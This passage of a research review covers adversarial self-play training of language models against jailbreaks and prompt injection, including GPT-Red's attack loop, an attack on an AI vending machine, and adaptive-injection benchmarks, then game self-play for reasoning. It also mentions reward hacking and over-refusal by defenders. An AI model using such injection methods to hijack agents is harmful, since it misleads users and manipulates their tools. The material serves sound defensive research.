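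### How much the attacker's learning adds

Paulus and colleagues' system, AdvGame, uses separate models for attack and defence. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender, and that sharing weights can lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues' results support the second concern for Llama 3.1, whose attacker refused 25% of the time, but not for Qwen, whose attackers refused about 0.1% of the time or less. Liu and colleagues used a single model for both roles partly to save memory and partly because they wanted a model to find and correct its own weaknesses.

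AdvGame also drops the strictly opposed rewards. Paulus and colleagues point out that an attacker that wins whenever the defender loses can succeed by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker instead earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

The resulting defender did much better than Self-RedTeam in Paulus and colleagues' tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell to 4.7% on HarmBench, 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 10.3% on DAN, and PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of requests. The gains were more uneven on Llama 3.1 8B, where DAN attacks still succeeded 42.0% of the time and the defender answered only 69.9% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

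Paulus and colleagues also ran a small cross-play test between training runs. They gave AdvGame's attacker ten tries at each HarmBench request and counted a success if any try worked. The attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam and 11.3% against AdvGame's own defender. The Self-RedTeam figure is a held-out result, though an attacker trained specifically against Self-RedTeam would probably succeed more often. AdvGame's defender had trained against this attacker, so its figure isn't held out.

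AdvGame includes the control that Self-RedTeam lacks, an attacker that rewrites prompts throughout training but never gets better at it.

| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Against a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Against a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The fixed attacker accounts for 99% of the total reduction on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. A learning attacker seems to help, but most of the protection comes from training on rewritten prompts of any kind. The largest gap in percentage points is again on WildJailbreak, which also supplied AdvGame's training requests.

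Another of their comparisons shows how training scores can mislead. AdvGame's judge normally compares two replies and picks the better one. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each reply separately, the reward curves looked better for both attacker and defender, yet attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They suspect reward hacking, but note that the two sets of curves aren't directly comparable because they came from different judges.

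### Attackers that transfer but repeat themselves

A strong attacker is useful even without a co-trained defender, provided that it works on models it hasn't seen. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward r receives the weight

(r − μ) / σ

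where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, so training favours attempts that beat the group average.

These attackers trained against GPT-4.1, which also graded their attempts, but HarmBench's separate classifier graded the final tests. The best attacker, a 14B model that could send up to five messages, succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1. Against three models not used in its training, it succeeded on 82.0% (Phi-4-mini), 88.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 86.0% (Gemma 2 9B). The attacker's willingness to attack doesn't alone explain these results, because a Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on only 13.5% of requests against GPT-4.1.

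The transfer results come from attackers trained against a fixed opponent, so they don't show that co-training makes attackers more general. For co-training, Bullwinkel and colleagues started with an attacker that already had some training and alternated between updating the attacker and the defender, ten steps at a time. Starting both from scratch let the defender dominate, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than producing strong ones.

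Training against a 14B attacker cut attack success on a Qwen2.5-7B defender from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. The defender was again weakest on DAN, where attack success fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The stronger attacker also made the defender more cautious. It answered 88.8% of innocent WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 95.6% after training against a 7B attacker and 99.2% before training.

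Bullwinkel and colleagues compare these results with figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame that they copied from Paulus and colleagues, whose measurements of the same original model are quite different. On XSTest, the original model answered 95.6% of the harmless questions in Bullwinkel's study and 82.4% in Paulus's. After training, Bullwinkel's defender answered 95.6% and AdvGame's answered 81.2%, so neither method changed the rate much, and most of the gap between the two defenders existed before training. The WildJailbreak rate also varied across three repeats of Bullwinkel's recipe, averaging 21.8% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so a gap of a few points between single runs means little.

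The attackers' main flaw is that they settled on a narrow set of ways to frame a request as training went on. The GRPO formula helps explain this, because a framing that works reliably earns an above-average reward and an attempt earns nothing extra for being different. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies on attackers trained against GPT-4.1. A bonus for less predictable wording increased variety slightly but lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. A method that balances how each update affects predictability left variety and attack success almost unchanged. Neither remedy led to substantially new strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this narrowness may be why the co-trained defender struggled with DAN.

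*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained against a fixed defender, where 78% of the attacks were questions about stealing or killing. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues kept populations of attackers and defenders. Each new model trains against a mixture of the opposing population, and attackers earn a bonus for attacks that differ in meaning from earlier ones. They also tracked exploitability as the populations grew, but they used trained models as the best responses, so their estimates can be too low.

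Self-play may help by making attacks more varied, even where it adds little to the defender's scores. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 known tactics. The most common tactic made up 86.3% of attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender, compared with 29.8% for the self-play attacker. They summarise the spread as an effective number of tactics, 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is each tactic's share. Four equally common tactics would give 4. The self-play attacker scored 4.6 and the other 1.9, but three tactics still accounted for 82% of the self-play attacks, so most of the 35 were rarely or never used.

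### A common arena

These studies would be easier to compare if every attacker met every defender under the same judge. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an arena built for this purpose. Attack and defence programs compete over a target model through a shared interface, and nobody has to disclose their weights. The defence can block an attack, rewrite it or filter the target's reply, and a judge then scores the round.

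ACEA plants invented secrets, such as fake account numbers, in the target's records, which lets the judge check whether a leak is real or the target made it up. When the defence blocks an attack, the arena still generates the reply the target would have given and scores it privately. Without this step, blocked attacks would look the same in the results whether they were weak or dangerous.

The arena also records whether the defence or the target stopped each attack. In one 30-round test with a minimal defence, no attack succeeded, but the target refused all 30 unaided and the defence blocked none. The choice of target can matter more than the attacker or the defence. With the same attacker and the same weak defence, attacks succeeded in none of 30 rounds against one target and in 70% of rounds against another, a 3B model. These experiments are small, and Shen and colleagues found that three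 repeats of one pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%.

Shen and colleagues haven't yet used ACEA to compare co-trained systems, though they list several more, including MAGIC and CHASE. A full cross-play matrix would test the attackers from Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and the GRPO study against the defenders from all three. In ACEA, each defender would serve as the target, because its protection is in its weights rather than in a separate filter. The matrix would also need columns for the original model and a defender-only control. Without them, a low attack success rate could reflect the model's earlier safety training, or ordinary practice at refusing, as easily as anything it learned from an opponent.

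## Attack-and-defence training of a production model

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play on a far larger scale than Self-RedTeam. Training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, one of its commercial models. GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red much better than earlier models do. Its resistance to other attackers is less certain, because nobody seems to have published a test of GPT-5.6 by an independent attacker that adapts to it.

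GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions that it should ignore. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in an email, web page, file or other material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker.

### How GPT-Red trains

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it alongside a collection of defenders. Each training round had seven steps.

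1. The system picks a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises.
4. The attacker submits one final attack, and the system discards the practice attempts.
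5. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
6. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Because the defender has to finish its task, it can't win by refusing everything. OpenAI says in a companion announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), that it also tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and found the model's normal abilities unaffected.

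The validity check restricts the attacker to changes a real outsider could make. GPT-Red may change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's instructions. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require a particular format. Programs and language models enforce these rules. Without them, the attacker could earn rewards by editing parts of the task that no outsider could reach, and the defender would train on attacks that can't happen.

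Wallace and colleagues judge the checks highly effective, but they base this on inspection rather than a measured error rate. Some valid direct attacks also exploited ambiguity in a rule or in the grading code, so the defender failed without clearly doing anything wrong. OpenAI has since revised the grading to make such attacks harder, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### Why one defender was not enough

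In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers did. The same attacks won't always work against defenders with different strengths, so the attacker has to look for each defender's weaknesses. Ma and colleagues had used populations of models for much the same reason.

To see whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had succeeded against each one on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to each defender. This is evidence that the attacks varied across defenders, though the attacker might still have only one way of beating each. To judge variety against a single defender, Wallace and colleagues rely on reading samples, and they give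 no count of tactics like the one for Self-RedTeam.

Variety matters because training a defender on narrow attacks can make it more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) cite an experiment in which researchers added machine-written attacks that clustered around two templates to a defender's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* also reports that Google DeepMind rewards its automated attacker for finding new kinds of manipulation rather than new wordings.

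### How good is the attacker?

Wallace and colleagues ran a cross-play test on a direct-injection task. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't cycling through the same strategies, at least within that training run.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. The resulting attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more likely to repeat themselves. This comparison, which Bullwinkel and colleagues' study lacked, favours co-training, but Wallace and colleagues mention it only briefly and without figures.

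Another experiment tested whether a learning attacker produces a better defender. In AdvGame, most of the protection had come from training against an attacker that never improved. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could practise on the defender, and one trained through self-play. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the most robust defender.

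The test probably makes self-play look more effective than it is, though. The score averages direct-injection tests, and most of OpenAI's tests of this kind use attacks from attackers it trained itself. The exception is Tensor Trust, a set of attacks that people wrote while playing an online game.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) using a 2025 public competition in which the red-teamers tried indirect injections on AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, which differ from those in GPT-Red's training, and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

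Some of this gap comes from practice rather than skill. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack with no access to the defender, and much better when it could test its drafts on the defender. But GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of practice queries, so its training did help. Wallace and colleagues add that a person may still think of a scenario or a class of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. The competition fixed the scenarios in advance, so people had little chance to show this advantage.

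Two smaller tests used complete agents. In ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red continued to make progress after that. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

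### Four tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's main tests of GPT-5.6 against indirect injection differ in how much they share with its training.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Do the attacks adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest half of a set of attacks | GPT-Red | no | between 50% and 89% resisted |
| Held-out datasets and agentic coding | apparently GPT-Red | no | between 50% and 89% resisted |
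| Fresh attacks on the 2025 competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | yes | under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Recorded attacks from the 2025 competition | people | no | 100% resisted |

For the first test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples, but the attacker and the kinds of task were the same in training and testing.

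Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on data kept out of training, which consisted of one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. Gains on this data show that resistance learned on some tasks carries over to others. The share of attacks resisted in this test and the first ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so in the worst case nearly half the attacks still worked. These figures aren't estimates of everyday risk, because Wallace and colleagues chose attacks that had already succeeded against other models.

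The best-known result comes from the fresh attacks, which GPT-Red could revise as it queried GPT-5.6. OpenAI switched off the extra safeguards that normally surround the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates of 3.77% against Sol, the largest of the model's three versions, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. For direct injections, the rate against Sol was about 0.05%.

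These rates count successful attacks per query, and a real attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 44% in 15 attempts and 91% in 64. The true figures are probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the easier scenarios, but a success rate below 4% per attempt doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will usually fail.

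The more serious limitation is that GPT-Red also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so only the scenarios were new to the model. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, not against GPT-5.6 itself. The KataGo studies suggest that such a test may miss weaknesses an attacker could find with more training, since further training restored much of a beaten adversary's success. The equivalent test here would be to freeze GPT-5.6, train GPT-Red against it and measure how often the attacks succeed. OpenAI may well end up with that success rate, since it plans to train stronger attackers on each new generation of models.

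The recorded human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them for older models and could not revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted. The automatic grader counted one success, which was found to be a grading error. A perfect score on old attacks is also no longer unusual. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that recorded attacks from the same arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. GPT-5.5 had already scored 100% on OpenAI's older test of known attacks through connected apps, so that test could not show any further improvement.

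None of the four tests isolates GPT-Red's contribution. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with earlier models rather than with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. The earlier models differ from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, and earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to several of them, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

The protection appears to be specific to injections. OpenAI also tests its models with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful help. The attackers in this test adapt over several messages, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well against them as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several messages, so the result is roughly what we would expect if defenders mostly learn to resist the attacks they train against. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional rather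 than definitive.

### Newer recordings and adaptive attackers

GPT-5.6 did less well in an outside test by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. The test used 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's arenas in the first months of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks are also recordings, but newer. The perfect score on the 2025 attacks may therefore be partly due to their age, although the newer test also covers more kinds of task and allows repeated attempts.

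OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, and the same test provides a check on that model. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-Red's success rate fell from 3.77% against Sol to 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold. When GPT-Red's rates are converted to 15 attempts with the formula above, they fall from 44% to 3%, still about 14-fold. Some of Astra's improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's attacks. However, the tests also use different scenarios, and a threefold reduction against an outside company's attacks is a substantial gain.

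For jailbreaks, OpenAI did test Astra against held-out adaptive attackers, which it describes as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This is stronger evidence of general robustness than the GPT-Red score, though OpenAI built these attackers as well.

The clearest independent evidence on adaptation concerns GPT-5.5. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from real websites and tried them on seven models acting as browsing agents. When an injection failed, other companies' models rewrote it using feedback from the attempt, for up to 64 attempts per task. The table covers four of the seven models and shows the share of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded.

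| Model | Original injection | Adapted, within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

GPT-5.5 had the best score of the seven models on the recorded injections, but Sonnet 5 was much harder to break once the attacks could adapt. Kimi K2 scored almost as well as GPT-5.5 on the recorded injections but was the easiest to break with adaptive attacks. The recorded injections therefore gave the wrong ranking as well as understating the risk.

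GPT-5.5's failures were mostly the milder kind. Adapted attacks succeeded in 81.43% of the tasks where the goal was to change its answer, but in only 28.52% of those where the goal was to make it change something else, such as a file or a message. GPT-5.6 had more training against injections and would probably do better, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

The result of an adaptive test also depends on the strength of the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had teams of AI agents search for injections and share notes on what worked. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the defender take a random and usually harmless action, so that the defender couldn't succeed merely by recognising danger. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each defender resisted the attack for 150 queries.

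| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget of 320. Testing with only the three weaker attackers would have made it seem unbreakable. Even a strong general attacker can overlook a weakness. In another test, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60% of scenarios against an adaptive attacker that could try anything, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single type of attack.

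Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests, because the company keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues say that most developers of adaptive attackers do the same. The only reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its safeguards on, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6. An arena like ACEA, which lets developers enter attackers without disclosing the weights, could test GPT-Red against other companies' models and those companies' attackers against GPT-5.6.

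## Language games: new opponents and transfer to reasoning tests

Researchers who train language models on games usually hope that the skills will transfer, so that a model that practises poker also gets better at maths.

The trained models beat some opponents they never trained with and score higher on reasoning tests. But much of both improvements seems to come from making fewer illegal moves and learning to write out reasoning before answering. When a model can already do these things, self-play usually adds three points or less on reasoning tests.

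### Adversarial Taboo

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it by accident. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but can't say it. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess at any time, winning if the guess is correct and losing if it is wrong. If neither player wins within a set number of turns, the game is a draw. For example, if the word is "umbrella", the attacker might ask what the defender takes out on a rainy day. The defender loses if it answers "an umbrella", but if it realizes that this is the secret word, it can announce it as a guess and win.

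*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used this game in an early self-play experiment called SPAG. Llama 2 7B and Baichuan 2 13B couldn't follow the rules reliably, so they first learned by copying GPT-4's games. Each model then went through three rounds of self-play, with secret words from a list of 50,000 common words. After each round, it trained on the winners' moves, mixed with ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve its general abilities.

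The outside opponent was GPT-4, which played each model twice on each of 168 words, once in each role. The models' win rates rose after every round of training. Cheng and colleagues excluded games in which a player broke the rules, so the higher win rates didn't come from losing fewer games to rule violations. However, GPT-4 wasn't a fully independent opponent, because the models had learned the game from it.

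Llama's average score on eight tests, mostly of reasoning, rose from 49.2 to 52.6. Copying GPT-4 raised it to 50.2, and further training on the instruction examples alone raised it to 51.2. The first round of self-play, which used the same examples, reached 51.7, so self-play itself added about 0.5 points in that round. The equivalent figure for Baichuan was 0.3. Two more rounds added another 0.9 points for Llama and 0.7 for Baichuan.

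Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama on two cooperative guessing games, 20 Questions and Guess My City. Self-play on these games slightly lowered its average score, so practising a word game isn't enough on its own to raise it. They attribute Adversarial Taboo's better result to its competitive play, but they also suspect that Guess My City covers too narrow a range of topics. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

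### SPIRAL's three games

SPIRAL, the system from Liu and colleagues that learns noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game, needs no stage of copying a stronger model. After a game with result R, it updates the running average b for that game and seat, then subtracts b from R:

b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R

A = R − b

The advantage A determines how strongly training reinforces the moves from that seat. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win gives an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and replied with bare moves such as "bet". Around step 150, its maths accuracy fell from 35% to 12%.

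The table shows average scores on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge. As a control, Liu and colleagues trained each model to copy 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
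| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat copying on all five models, so seeing good play doesn't fully explain the gains. The three base models, which had little or no training in following instructions, gained 8.0 to 10.5 points. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4.

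To find out whether the opponent has to improve, Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against a random player made the model worse. Training against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, then levelled off below self-play on the reasoning tests. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model's win rate stayed near 50%, so choosing between the two by win rate would have meant picking the weaker reasoner.

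Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit Gemini's fixed patterns of play. The model may also have learned slowly at first. If a model loses every game, R is always −1, b approaches −1, and the advantage approaches 0, so the model gets almost no training signal. An opponent that was always about as strong as the model would avoid this problem, even if it weren't a copy of the model.

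Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) found some support for this explanation in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*. They trained Qwen2-7B on six games against a random player, itself and a tree-search program set to six strengths. Before training, the model won 57% of games against the random player and 5% against the strongest program. Self-play gave the best results against outside opponents and the most even mix of good and bad moves to learn from. Repeating examples from games against the weakest tree-search program to match the number from self-play made the results worse.

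### New opponents and illegal moves

The choice of outside opponent strongly affects how large the improvement looks. After self-play, Zhang and colleagues' model won 54.8% of its games against GPT-4, up from 28.4%. Against the strongest tree-search program, its win rate rose only from 5.8% to 10.6%. Nearly all of that increase came from Kuhn poker, where luck plays a large part, and the model still lost every game of Connect Four and Nim. Zhang and colleagues also applied SPAG's training method to the same six games. The resulting model averaged 41.7% against four outside opponents, slightly less than a model trained to copy the moves from winning games (43.5%).

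Liu and colleagues tested their 4B model against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an opponent it hadn't faced in training. The table gives its win rates, including those for the last three games, which SPIRAL didn't use in training.

| Player | Noughts and crosses | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
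| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| After self-play | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

The base model played worse than random at two games, probably because it often lost by making illegal or unreadable moves. At Pig Dice, self-play raised its win rate from 0.2% to 99.8%, but an instruction-tuned model without this training won 97.6% of the time. Across all six games, the instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% and the self-play model 59.5%. The self-play model did better on the three unfamiliar games, by 2 to 9 points.

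Testing against a single outside opponent can also miss large differences between players. Liu and colleagues trained a specialist on each of the three games, and all three specialists won about 98% of their Pig Dice games against Gemini. When the specialists played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%.

Illegal moves had a particularly clear effect in a study of noughts and crosses that didn't use self-play. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, rewarded small models for choosing the best move in a position, which a program had worked out in advance. They then had trained and untrained versions of a 1.5B model play full games in an arena that included leading commercial models. An illegal or unreadable move forfeited the game. The untrained version forfeited 121 of its 160 games, while the trained version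 forfeited none of its 154. The trained version's Elo rating was 1525 and the untrained version's was 1287, a gap that predicts a score of about 80% for the stronger player. Because the untrained version forfeited so many games, its rating is weak evidence of how well it could play if it kept to the rules.

The trained version also learned some strategy, and 77% of its moves were optimal in the games it completed. To check whether the answer format explained the improvement, Nagar and Tan forced untrained models to use the required template. These models found the best move at most 8.0% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for trained models. However, the template corrects only the layout of the answer. The untrained models were probably still naming illegal moves, because a random legal move would be optimal 39% of the time in positions with five or more choices. In those positions, the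 trained 1.5B model chose an optimal move 64% of the time, and its lead over random play is a fairer measure of the strategy it learned.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of games. GPT-5 wrote 26 new games based on SPIRAL's three. A model from a different family then wrote a second program for each game from its written rules, and the researchers rejected any game where the two programs gave different results. Changes to the rules, board size and notation produced 336 variants. In training, the model first copied games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then practised by self-play.

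Li and colleagues tested the models on 54 variants kept out of training. The opponent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and illegal moves counted as losses. The table shows the share of best-of-three series that each model won.

| Training games | After copying | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL's three games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| GameSmith's games | 39.7% | 42.5% |

The GameSmith model led by 13 points before self-play and by 9 after. Each figure comes from 702 series, so the model's 2.8-point gain from self-play could be chance. The test also favours GameSmith somewhat, because its model had trained on other variants of the same games. Illegal moves affected the results here too. After self-play, the SPIRAL model lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or reaching the length limit before answering.

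### Other explanations for higher test scores

Better formatting can raise a test score, just as fewer illegal moves raise a win rate. The grading program usually looks for the final answer in a marked box, so a model that solves the problem but puts its answer elsewhere gets no credit. A model trained on games learns to finish with a move that a program can read, and that habit could carry over to maths tests.

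Li and colleagues tried to isolate this effect by removing the reasoning from their copied games and keeping only the boxed moves. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning tests fell from 45.5 to 28.8, so learning to use the box didn't help by itself. But this training also taught the model to answer before reasoning, which it did 99.9% of the time. So the experiment can't show how much a model gains from learning to reason first and then box its answer.

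In a second, more informative control, Li and colleagues had the same teacher solve ordinary logic, spatial and maths problems in the same format, and trained the model on an equal amount of this text. Its average rose to 60.8, compared with 60.6 after copying SPIRAL's games and 62.5 after copying GameSmith's. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require games. Games may still teach something extra, since the GameSmith model did better at maths (45.7 against 40.6) even though 43% of the non-game examples were competition maths. On Mistral Nemo, however, training on the non-game examples gave an overall score 5.8 points higher.

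These scores also show that the gain from self-play depends heavily on the starting checkpoint, the model version from which self-play begins. On Qwen3-4B-Base, copying GameSmith's games added 17.0 points, and self-play added another 2.4. Across the four models that Li and colleagues tested, copying accounted for 84% to 97% of the total gain. They also added a copying stage to SPIRAL's recipe, after which self-play on the three games added 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and between 0.2 and 1.1 on the others. Without that stage, Liu and colleagues had gained 10.5 points on Qwen3-4B-Base. The two studies used different tests, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn much of what it would gain from SPIRAL by copying a stronger model.

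Choosing which checkpoint to report can also create an apparent gain. Suppose researchers save seven equally good versions of a model, and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If they report the version with the highest score, it will look about 0.7 points better than it is, on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the version by its score on a separate set of questions, or by fixing the number of training steps in advance.

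Li and colleagues report the final version of each copying run but a selected checkpoint from each self-play run. This matters most when they use SPIRAL's running averages on GameSmith's games. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the score peaked early and then spent most of the run below its starting point, so the reported rise from 62.5 to 62.7 isn't good evidence of improvement. The problem is that with hundreds of variants, each average rests on only a few games. Li and colleagues' alternative, CRAB, replaces b with

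(n · ȳ + 4m) / (n + 4)

where ȳ is the average result of the n other games of the same variant and seat in the current batch, and m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size. When n is 4, the two count equally. With CRAB, the model stayed above its starting point at every checkpoint they tested, so selection can't explain that gain.

Small tests and different test settings also make the results less certain. Liu and colleagues report a score of 73.4% for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, while Li and colleagues report 63.2%. The difference is about as large as SPIRAL's average gain, so comparing one study's trained model with another's untrained model would be misleading.

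In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's code. Their trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, while the untrained model scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The test has only 40 questions, so Feng and colleagues' scores correspond to 18 and 20 correct answers. Liu and colleagues' scores are less noisy because they averaged 32 attempts at each question, but the failure to reproduce their gain is still a reason for caution.

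Feng and colleagues' own system, Stratagem, scored 60%. It trains on SPIRAL's three games, but GPT-4 also rates how abstract the model's reasoning is (φ) and whether it develops during the game (ψ). The advantage A becomes A · φ + 0.2ψ. This rewards the model for writing what GPT-4 rates highly, a problem that SPIRAL avoided by basing rewards on the games' rules. Stratagem also beat the rerun of SPIRAL at all three unfamiliar games, but each game had only ten matches, and the largest lead was two wins.

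Another possible explanation is that the reward hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models get better at maths even when rewarded at random. One possible reason is that training strengthens useful habits the model already has, whatever the reward measures. This is a concern for SPIRAL, GameSmith and Stratagem, which all rely mainly on Qwen models.

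Testing other model families helps, but the evidence so far is mixed. SPIRAL added 8.0 points on Octothinker, a Llama-family model whose developers had given it extra training to make it respond better to reinforcement learning. The ordinary Llama model gained 2.0 points.

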